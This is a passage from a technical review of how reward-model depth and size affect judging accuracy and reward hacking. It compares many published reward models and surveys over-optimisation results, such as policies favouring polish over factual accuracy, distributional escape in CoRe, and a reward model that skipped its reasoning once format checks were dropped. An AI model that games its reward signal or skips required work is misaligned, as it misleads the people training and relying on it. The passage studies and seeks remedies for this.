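Few researchers have cut one backbone at several depths, but many have trained reward models on several sizes of backbone from the same family. These size studies are only indirect evidence about depth, because a larger model usually also has wider hidden states and better pretraining. The most useful comparisons come from families in which two sizes have the same number of layers. Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring offer another comparison, because they add computation steps without adding layers.

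### WorldPM and 15 million votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair has two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes is the preferred answer. The backbones were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, which have 28, 28 and 80 layers respectively. *WorldPM* tracked the Bradley-Terry loss during a single pass through the data, on 12 test sets sorted into three groups.

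| Group | What the tests contain | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Inserted factual errors, and polished answers that are off-topic or incomplete | Fell at every size |
| Objective | Mathematics, code, knowledge and checkable instructions | 1.5B: no useful fall; 7B: weak falls on two tests; 72B: fell on all six |
| Subjective | Choices by chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4 | No lasting fall at any size |

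Where the loss fell, it followed the power law loss = a·D^(−b), where D is the number of pairs. If b were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the loss by 21 per cent.

The adversarial group comes closest to testing honesty, because its wrong answers can read well and still mislead. Even the smallest model kept improving on it with more data, so a 28-layer backbone can learn to notice planted errors. Size mattered much more on the objective tests, which require a model to know or work out the right answer. Depth can't explain why the 7B model did better than the 1.5B one. It could explain some of the 72B model's further advantage, but so could width and pretraining.

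Style strongly affects the subjective results. Early in training, the models were already 82 per cent accurate on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, and this barely changed afterwards. On pairs where the preferred answer was shorter, accuracy started at 57 per cent and rose slowly with more data. The models apparently learned to favour length first and other qualities later. With more data and larger backbones, their choices depended less on length, which lowered their scores on tests whose labels partly favour longer answers. After Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model outperformed the 7B one except on GPT-4's labels.

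Subtle harm fits none of the three groups, and the separate safety tests show no simple benefit from size. The loss fell and levelled off on requests that were really harmful, but it rose late in training on requests that only looked harmful, as the models became more cautious. On a harmlessness test that mixes both kinds of request, the 1.5B model improved and the 72B model got worse. Models probably learn little about when to refuse from votes on technical answers, so the labels may explain these results better than the backbones do.

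For a second size comparison in the same work, Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary 7B and 72B backbones, without the StackExchange data, on three smaller preference datasets. The table shows the 72B model's gain over the 7B model, in percentage points, after correction for length and formatting.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
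| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +6.7 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Polished wrong answers | +4.3 | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| Inserted factual errors | +2.7 | 0.0 | +3.5 |
| Chatbot users' choices | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Harmlessness | −3.3 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

The larger backbone helped most with knowledge and didn't help with harmlessness. It also gave almost no advantage on MATH, despite being ten times the size. But when both backbones were trained on StackExchange first, the 72B model led on MATH by 5.5, 3.8 and 2.9 points. The smaller datasets alone evidently did not bring out this advantage. A truncation experiment could hide the value of the upper layers in the same way.

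### Equal depth in the Skywork series

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained ordinary reward models on seven backbones with the same 26 million preference pairs. Among the Qwen3 backbones, the 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, and the 4B and 8B models both have 36. The table gives each model's dimensions and its scores on RewardBench 2.

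| Backbone | Layers | Width | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 71.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 34.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 65.8 | 45.0 | 72.7 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 48.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 2,560 | 77.3 | 46.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 | 96.6 | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 4,096 | 79.8 | 49.1 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
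| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 60.9 | 45.6 | 59.6 | 87.3 | 89.3 | 43.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 76.2 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 67.7 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |

The Qwen3 scores can then be split into gains at equal depth and gains where the number of layers also rose.

| Step | Layers | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
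|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B to 1.7B | Same | +7.6 | +5.0 | +1.1 | +4.7 | +9.1 | +14.7 | +7.0 |
| 1.7B to 4B | 8 more | +11.5 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +3.1 | +8.1 | +18.7 | +7.2 |
| 4B to 8B | Same | +2.5 | +2.9 | +3.8 | +1.8 | −0.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |

The overall score rises by 16.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, and 9.7 of those points come from steps that add no layers. Width and better pretraining can therefore account for more than half of the improvement.

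The step that adds layers matters more for Factuality than for Safety. It accounts for 11.5 of the 21.6 points gained in Factuality, compared with 3.1 of 9.6 in Safety. Safety scores were already high, which left less room for gains, but the pattern also holds for errors. Over the three steps, Factuality errors fell by 18, 34 and 11 per cent, with layers added in the second step. Safety errors fell by 30, 28 and 23 per cent, so adding layers had no visible extra effect there.

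This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is weak. The step from 1.7B to 4B adds layers and also widens the hidden state by a quarter. Factuality gains 9 points more in this step than in the next, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 5 points if the models' errors are independent. Math doesn't follow the pattern, since it gained least when layers were added, but with only 183 Math prompts, all three of its gains could be due to chance.

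RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, shows more clearly what small models get wrong. The right answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in hard pairs. From Qwen3 0.6B to 8B, accuracy on easy pairs rose only from 90.3 to 91.9 per cent, while accuracy on hard pairs rose from 54.8 to 70.1 per cent. The smaller models evidently relied more on style. Just over half of the gain on hard pairs came in the step that added layers, and the rest came in steps between models of equal depth.

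Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B have the same width, 2,048 numbers per hidden state, but Llama has 16 layers and Qwen3 has 28. The Qwen3 model leads by 13.1 points in Math, 4.9 in Factuality and 1.8 in Safety, and trails slightly in Focus. The order of these differences fits the hypothesis well, but the two families also had different pretraining. At a width of 4,096, the 32-layer Llama model beats the 36-layer Qwen3 model in every category.

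Changing the preference data can matter as much as changing the backbone. The earlier Skywork model, which is SARM's full-depth comparison, has the same Llama 3.1 8B backbone as the new version but was trained on far fewer pairs. The new version scores 14.9 points higher in Factuality and 17.5 points higher in Math. The Math gain is more than three times the gain from Qwen3 0.6B to 8B.

### TinyRM: small but not shallow

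In *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025), models with 400 million parameters came close to a 70-billion-parameter reward model on two of the three domains of the original RewardBench. This seems to be evidence that reward models don't need large backbones.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, 400M, one specialist per domain | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| TinyRM, 400M, one model for all domains | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
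| TinyRM, 150M, one specialist per domain | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

The 400M backbone, ModernBERT-large, has 28 layers, as many as Qwen3 1.7B, so TinyRM shows what a narrow model can do, not what a shallow one can. For the chat specialist, Pan froze the lower 26 layers and trained only the top two.

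Several parts of the setup could explain the results. ModernBERT is an encoder, so it can attend to later tokens, which can reduce the depth some tasks need. The prompt also includes both responses and ends with a blank for the number of the better one, whereas a standard reward model scores each response without seeing the other. Pan acknowledges that this difference makes the comparison with leaderboard models unequal.

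Specialisation probably helped too. The single model for all domains scored lower than the specialists, by 14.5 points in reasoning and 10.1 in safety. But the reasoning specialist also used DoRA, a method that restricts training to a small update of each weight matrix, and the combined model did not. Pan left experiments to separate these causes for later work.

TinyRM's weakest domain is chat, where the 70B model leads by 10.9 points. Extra training on conversations raised TinyRM's score to 83.9. Pan also merged the specialists by averaging their weights, but no merged model did well in every domain. The benchmark may overstate TinyRM's ability, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that improvements in RewardBench scores from about 80 to above 90 often didn't carry over to newer tests. Parameter count alone doesn't determine which judgements are hard for a small model. The DeBERTa model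 in the table is also an encoder and the same size as TinyRM, but it does best in chat and worse than guessing in reasoning.

### How a reward model reasons before scoring

A generative reward model can write out an assessment before giving a verdict. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which first writes principles for judging responses to the given prompt. It then critiques each response against those principles and scores it with a whole number from 1 to 10. During training, the model is rewarded when it gives the best response the highest score.

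Whole-number scores often tie, so the model can assess each response several times and add up the scores. If response A gets 7, 8 and 7 in three attempts and response B gets 7, 6 and 7, the first attempt alone gives a tie, but the totals are 22 and 20. An extra reward model can also discard poor assessments before the scores are added.

*RM-R1* (2025) adapts the reasoning to the task. Its models write a rubric for chat, while for mathematics and code they solve the problem and compare the responses with their solution.

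### Matched comparisons by category

Measuring what reasoning adds requires holding the backbone and the training data fixed. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this by training three reward models from Qwen3-4B on the same set of about 43,000 examples: a standard scalar model, a generative model and a hybrid called LatentRM. In LatentRM, one copy of the backbone writes an assessment, and a second copy reads it and scores the responses with a linear head. The first copy is rewarded for text that makes the correct ranking more probable under the second copy's scores. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench and on PPE, a benchmark of responses with checkable answers.

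| Test | Scalar | Generative | LatentRM | LatentRM's gain over scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 71.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | +19.8 |
| Graduate-level science (PPE) | 58.4 | 59.1 | 70.0 | +11.6 |
| Knowledge (PPE) | 71.0 | 73.0 | 80.6 | +9.6 |
| Inserted factual errors (RM-Bench) | 71.9 | 75.0 | 78.5 | +6.6 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 65.0 | 66.4 | 66.8 | +1.8 |
| Safety (RM-Bench) | 94.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 | +0.3 |
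| Instruction following (PPE) | 64.1 | 52.3 | 55.4 | −8.7 |

Reasoning helped most in mathematics and hardly at all in safety. On a separate safety test from the same source as the training data, the scalar model did better than both others. Reasoning also reduced reliance on style. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, LatentRM scored 81.3 per cent and the scalar model 61.6, though LatentRM scored 3.2 points lower than the scalar model on easy pairs. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

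Some of LatentRM's advantage could come from receiving all the responses together, since the scalar model scored them separately. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) removes that difference by comparing reasoning models with DirectJudge models. The DirectJudge models had the same backbones and training data and also received both responses together, but they gave a verdict without reasoning first.

| RewardBench category | 7B: direct | 7B: reasoning | 32B: direct | 32B: reasoning |
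|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |

Only the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, improved clearly at both sizes. Written reasoning didn't consistently help on Chat Hard, which includes well-written answers that don't follow the instruction. However, DirectJudge isn't a scalar model. Its backbones had also learned to write long chains of reasoning before this training, so having to give a verdict immediately may have put them at a disadvantage.

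These gains roughly match SARM's losses when Zhang and colleagues cut it to 10 layers, which were largest in mathematics, smaller on facts and slight in safety. But all the models that reasoned had complete backbones, so this doesn't establish that reasoning would restore what truncation removes.

How a model turns its reasoning into a score also matters. Averaged over PPE's five tests, Lee and colleagues' generative model scored 64.0 per cent, slightly below the scalar model's 65.8, while LatentRM scored 72.1. The generative DeepSeek-GRM also trailed the scalar DeepSeek-BTRM on PPE's correctness tests, by 60.4 to 66.7, though it led on RewardBench by 88.5 to 81.7. Both DeepSeek models use Gemma-2-27B, but their training data may differ.

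*Open Rubric System* (2026) attributes scalar models' trouble with hard pairs to a basic limitation of scoring every prompt with a single mechanism. The Skywork results make that doubtful, because the scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.5 per cent on RM-Bench's hard pairs, compared with 81.3 per cent for LatentRM. Skywork trained it on 26 million pairs, so enough data may give a scalar model much of the benefit of reasoning.

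### The cost, and when to pay it

Reasoning makes each judgement far slower, because the model runs its whole backbone again for every token it writes. Comparing responses in pairs adds more computation. A scalar model needs 32 passes to choose among 32 responses. The pairwise judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* writes out its reasoning for each comparison, and it needs 31 comparisons in a knockout tournament or 496 to compare every pair. On MATH, the knockout was only 0.3 points less accurate than comparing every pair.

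Reward models may also learn to avoid the extra computation that reasoning requires. When *Think Twice* (2025) stopped checking that its reward model followed a required format, the model wrote very little and skipped the intended reasoning.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one model to judge with or without reasoning. It first gives an immediate verdict, and reasons only if two measures of confidence are both low. One is the gap between the probabilities of the verdicts A and B, and the other reflects how much probability goes to irrelevant tokens.

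| Mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, immediate | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| 4B, always reasons | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 |
| 8B, immediate | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| 8B, always reasons | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| 8B, reasons when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 |

Both backbones have 36 layers. Without reasoning, doubling the parameters raised the RM-Bench score by 2.6 points, while letting the 4B model reason before its verdict raised it by 6.9. Selective reasoning reduced token use by 39 per cent on RewardBench, but by only 6 per cent on JudgeBench, which has harder questions.

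This method could make the same mistake as an early-exit reward model, by skipping the careful check when a polished wrong answer makes it overconfident. RM-Bench contains many such answers, and selective reasoning lowered the 8B model's score there by only 0.3 points. Wu and colleagues report overall scores in their main comparison, which could hide a larger drop in one category.

JudgeBench also shows which judgements benefit from longer reasoning. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list results for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, at different levels of effort. Its accuracy was 20.4 points higher at high effort than at low effort on reasoning questions and 16.7 points higher on coding, but only 4.5 higher on knowledge and 4.1 on mathematics. Longer reasoning can help a model work through a program or a logical puzzle, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Even at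 high effort, o3-mini scored 67.5 per cent on knowledge, while the scalar Skywork model on Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.6.

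## What shallow reward models mean for reward hacking

The comparisons so far evaluate reward models on fixed sets of responses. In use, a policy changes to raise its score, so it can produce more and more responses that exploit a small weakness in the reward model. The most direct experiment on reward depth, which used video, doesn't support the conclusion that deeper reward models are always harder to hack. The simple argument against truncation still holds under its assumptions. If the score barely tracks a quality, the policy earns little reward for improving it, so training mostly improves the qualities that the score does track. More optimisation then widens the gap between the policy's score and its real value.

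### Two qualities and a fixed budget

Suppose a policy has 10 units of effort to divide between polish and factual accuracy. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so returns diminish. People value the two equally, so the true value is √(polish effort) + √(accuracy effort). The best split is five units each, for a value of 4.47. A shallow reward model and a deeper one both give polish a weight of 1, but the shallow one gives accuracy a weight of 0.2 and the deeper one gives it 0.8.

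Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe such a policy as if it maximised the sum of its qualities, each multiplied by an effective weight:

effective weight = λr + (1 − λ)w

Here w is the weight people give the quality, r is its weight in the score, and λ is how strongly the score drives the policy's behaviour. At λ = 0.5, accuracy has an effective weight of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 under the shallow model, while polish keeps a weight of 1. With square-root returns, effort divides in proportion to the squares of these weights, so accuracy gets 0.36/1.36 of the budget, or 2.6 units.

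| λ | Shallow: effort on accuracy | Shallow: score | Shallow: true value | Deeper: effort on accuracy | Deeper: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.68 | 4.47 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 4.34 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.22 | 3.90 | 4.0 | 4.45 |

Optimising against the shallow model raises the score by 20 per cent but lowers the true value by 13 per cent, while optimising against the deeper one hardly changes the true value. The example starts from the ideal split, so optimisation can only lower the true value. A real policy usually has room to improve on both qualities, so its true value rises before it falls.

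Wang and Huang prove a general version for any number of qualities with diminishing returns. A quality missing from the score never gets more effort than is ideal, and the total value falls. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that employees neglect work their employer can't measure.

Truncation is more likely to weaken the score's response to a quality than to remove it. For that case, Wang and Huang define a distortion index, the effective weight divided by w. Only relative weights affect how effort is split, so their claim that a tracked quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1 isn't quite right. If three equally valued qualities have indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and returns to effort follow a square root, the first two each get 43 per cent of the effort, more than the ideal third. Truncation therefore shifts effort away from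 accuracy only if it weakens the score's response to accuracy more than its response to other qualities.

A builder can estimate these weights before training by damaging one quality of the responses at a time and measuring how far the score falls. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a full-depth reward model whose score is the average of five separate ratings from 1 to 5. Damaging the accuracy of 200 responses lowered the accuracy rating by 0.153 on average and the other ratings by less, so the score fell by less than 0.153. Damaging clarity lowered the clarity rating by 0.929 and the rating for following instructions by 0.858. The edits may have differed in severity, but a policy trained on this score would probably gain more from clear presentation than from correct facts, even though the reward model has all its layers.

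Two other results limit what the argument can show about depth. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a rewarded quality can also improve a neglected one, as when careful reasoning makes a response both more coherent and more accurate. They ran no experiments, so the size of this effect is unknown. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, if policies can vary continuously, the only non-trivial rewards that no policy can hack are those equivalent to the true reward. So extra layers might reduce hacking but can't rule it out.

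The damage also depends on how far the policy may move from the original, which RLHF usually limits by subtracting a penalty for drift. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/c), up to a common factor, where r is the response's score and c is the strength of the penalty. If a reward model overrates a polished falsehood by one point, the odds of that response over a correctly scored one rise by a factor of 2.7 when c is 1 and 55 when c is 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, in general, the effect of reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty falls.

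### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern well before these theories. The researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use to train the policy.

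They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly that gain erodes. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. Halving β would double both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

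As reward models grew, β fell under both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to failures on responses unlike the reward model's training data, so they interpret its decline as greater robustness. But their larger models presumably differed in width as well as depth. The gold model also gave each response only a single score, so we can't tell from its scores whether honesty deteriorated before tone.

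Their results weakly supported another idea, that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size. If that were true, truncation would do no harm unless it raised the loss.

Later experiments extended the pattern:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Lower-capacity models relied more on simple features such as length, as the two-quality argument would predict.
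- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found more hacking when the proxy had less training data or noisier labels. In some cases the true reward fell from the start.
- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that scaling models up to 32 billion parameters reduced hacking but didn't end it. Making the reward depend on the answer reversed its average direction from harmful to helpful, which greater size alone had not done.

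The most recent test of Gao and colleagues' setup, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), concerns data more than model size. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They found that the highest gold score a policy reached grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

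They also prove an upper limit of this form on how much any method can gain from M comparisons. Adding layers would not raise that limit, but the proof assumes that each response's reward is independent of every other's. A real reward model can use its pretraining to generalise between responses, and more depth could improve that generalisation.

### Four depths in CoRe

*CoRe* directly varies the depth of its reward models, which share the backbone of a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator. Each model pools the hidden states from one block and passes the result to a small scoring network.

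| Block | Updates before motion collapsed | Preference accuracy | Correlation with image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 420 | 68.2% | 0.41 |
| 8 | 850 | 76.4% | 0.54 |
| 12 | 510 | 74.1% | 0.43 |
| 16 | 290 | 71.6% | 0.37 |

The accuracy figures come from held-out preference pairs. The correlation is between the reward's scores for generated videos and an independent measure of image quality. Each update count is the number of updates until fewer than 30 per cent of the generator's videos showed clear motion.

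The version that reads block 16 failed first, after about a third as many updates as the block 8 version, so deeper rewards are not always harder to hack. Going from block 4 to block 8 helped on every measure, which supports the weaker claim that a reward can be too shallow.

The results also count against the idea that held-out performance determines robustness. The block 16 version was 3.4 points more accurate than the block 4 version but failed 130 updates sooner. Ranking the four versions by their correlation with image quality gives the same order as ranking them by how many updates they lasted, though a random ranking would match one time in 24.

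The shared backbone is a strong reason not to apply these results directly to language models. Updating the generator can change the features from which the reward is computed. Using features from a higher block gives the generator more layers through which to raise the score without improving the video, which might be why block 16 failed first. A language reward model is normally a separate, frozen network, so the policy can affect its score only through the text.

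Checking whether objects move may need few layers, so the experiment can't show what happens to a judgement that needs many, as judging honesty might. It also covers only one small generator, apparently with a single run per block.

*CoRe* also reports inconsistent scores for a run against a fixed reward. Before training, the generator scored 68.1 for motion and 67.9 for image quality. At step 500, one table gives 54.2 and 67.1, a loss of motion with little change in image quality. Another table gives 67.1 and 60.0 for the same step, which would mean that mainly image quality fell. The tables may describe different runs, but the block comparison relies on the motion measure, so the exact numbers in that comparison are less certain.

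*CoRe* attributes the collapse to what it calls distributional escape, in which the generator moves away from the data on which the reward was trained. At step 500 of the fixed-reward run, generated videos had an average reward of 0.753, compared with 0.554 for real ones. The generated videos also clustered together in the reward's feature space. In a larger sample, only 1.3 per cent of the nearest neighbours of a real or generated video came from the other group. The reward had no training examples in the region where the generated videos clustered, but it still gave them high scores.

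This failure differs from the one in the two-quality example, where the shallow model undervalues accuracy even on ordinary responses, so tests by category could reveal the problem before training. An escaped policy produces outputs that those tests don't contain, and adding layers doesn't provide the missing examples. Truncation could make either failure worse, but they would need different remedies.

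An experimenter could separate the two explanations in language by cutting one backbone at several depths, training a frozen reward model on each piece and optimising copies of the same policy against them. Independent judges would then rate factual accuracy, tone and safety separately at equal values of d. If the simple argument is right, accuracy should fall soonest with the shallowest reward model. If escape matters more, all three should deteriorate once the responses stop resembling the training data, even with the full backbone.

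### Reward variance

Accuracy can also fail to predict how quickly a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores vary across the responses a policy is likely to give to one prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning is slow when they are too close together. The time needed to raise the reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance across prompts at the start of training, so cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

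Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the true reward. They built one reward model that kept ArmoRM's exact ranking of responses but compressed the scores, giving it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. One of those models had a variance of 0.630 and correctly ranked only 66 per cent of pairs from the policy's own responses.

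After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The comparison includes only a few reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues note that more accurate models are usually less prone to hacking. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

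Truncation could raise or lower the variance of the scores. Suppose the scores in the two-quality example are weighted sums of polish and accuracy, which vary independently. If a policy's responses have a standard deviation of 0.1 in polish and 1 in accuracy, the shallow score has a variance of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and the deeper one has a variance of 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.65. The policy would learn slowly from the shallow model because its scores barely differ between responses. If the responses differed mostly in polish instead, the shallow scores would separate them well, and the policy would quickly learn to be polished.

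Something like the second case occurred when Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. The least accurate, built on the 18-layer Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy they tried. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in its score, but not in the true reward. The four models differed in much more than depth, so truncation may not be the cause. The variance problem doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best response.

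### Refitting the reward during training

The best-supported remedy is to keep retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, should add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and hacking never disappeared.

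*CoRe* updates its scoring network 10 times for every update to the generator. The training data includes generated videos, good real videos and poor real videos. Without the poor real videos, the network could learn to recognise real footage instead of judging quality. The generator gets no further reward once its score matches that of a comparable real video, and a separate penalty keeps its features close to that video's.

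These limits on the generator seem to matter. When *CoRe* kept refitting the reward but gave the generator a fixed target score and no such penalty, the motion score rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20. With the full method, motion reached 86.7 and six quality measures averaged 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original generator and 80.60 under a fixed reward.

The appendix makes that improvement less convincing. Its list of all runs doesn't include the 84.05 result, and the two versions of the full method it does list average 81.0 and 81.4, about the same as the original generator. It also describes only 100 further generator updates after a shared starting point, far fewer than the 850 that training with the fixed block 8 reward lasted without collapsing. The evidence that refitting delays collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos, and neither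 covers long training.

Refitting a reward model on new examples helps more directly when the policy has moved beyond the reward model's training data than when the reward model lacks depth. *CoRe* updates only the scoring network, so more examples can't add a quality that the features at a block don't contain in usable form. Updating the remaining layers might add it, but there seem to be no tests of this on truncated language reward models.

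### Adding information from other layers

R2M, Huang and colleagues' method, gives the reward model the policy's top-layer hidden states as well as the text. During training, it updates only the scoring head and the small attention module that reads those states. The table gives win rates in per cent under RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method. The chat scores are for Llama 3 8B and are adjusted for length.

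| Reward model | Chat | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Head refitted, no policy states | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Policy states, no refitting | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Neither change was reliable alone. Replacing the policy's states with random noise lowered the chat score to 25.4, so the states evidently carried useful information.

R2M looks well suited to a truncated reward model because the policy has already run its own upper layers, but Huang and colleagues used complete backbones. R2M also creates its own training labels by treating the highest-scoring response in each group as the best and the lowest-scoring as the worst. If the score favours polished falsehoods, these labels could reinforce the mistake. A builder would need some independently checked labels to teach the reward model a quality that the score misses.

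The evidence for combining several layers of the reward model itself is weaker. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang and colleagues compared probes on six layers with probes on the last layer alone. Using all six raised the average over four benchmarks by 0.84 points with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and by 0.18 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. They didn't optimise a policy against either version, so it's unclear whether combining layers makes hacking harder. The method also runs the full backbone.

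Another option is to combine several reward models, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes for ordinary RLHF. But if every model in the ensemble has the same truncated backbone, they may all miss the same errors. Disagreements between models of different depths might reveal more of these errors, but this also seems to be untested.

### Sending doubtful cases to a deeper judge

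To save compute, a developer could use a shallow reward model for most pairs and send uncertain ones to a stronger judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) tested this with ordinary reward models. With the same number of judge calls, sending uncertain pairs improved preference accuracy more than sending random pairs, and it produced better-aligned policies. This is the best-supported way to add depth only where it seems necessary, though the weaker model in those tests wasn't a truncated copy of the judge.

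The result depends on how the builder measures uncertainty. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), sending a better judge the cases with the smallest gap between the top scores captured only 5 per cent of the gain that an ideal choice of cases would have brought. Sending the cases where the first judge gave the widest confidence intervals captured 26 per cent. A small gap can mean that two responses are equally good, in which case a better judge adds little.

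As with early exit, a rule based on uncertainty misses confident mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shallow cue produces more and more of them. Random checks of high-scoring responses would help here too, and the builder could use the deeper judge's corrected labels to refit the reward.
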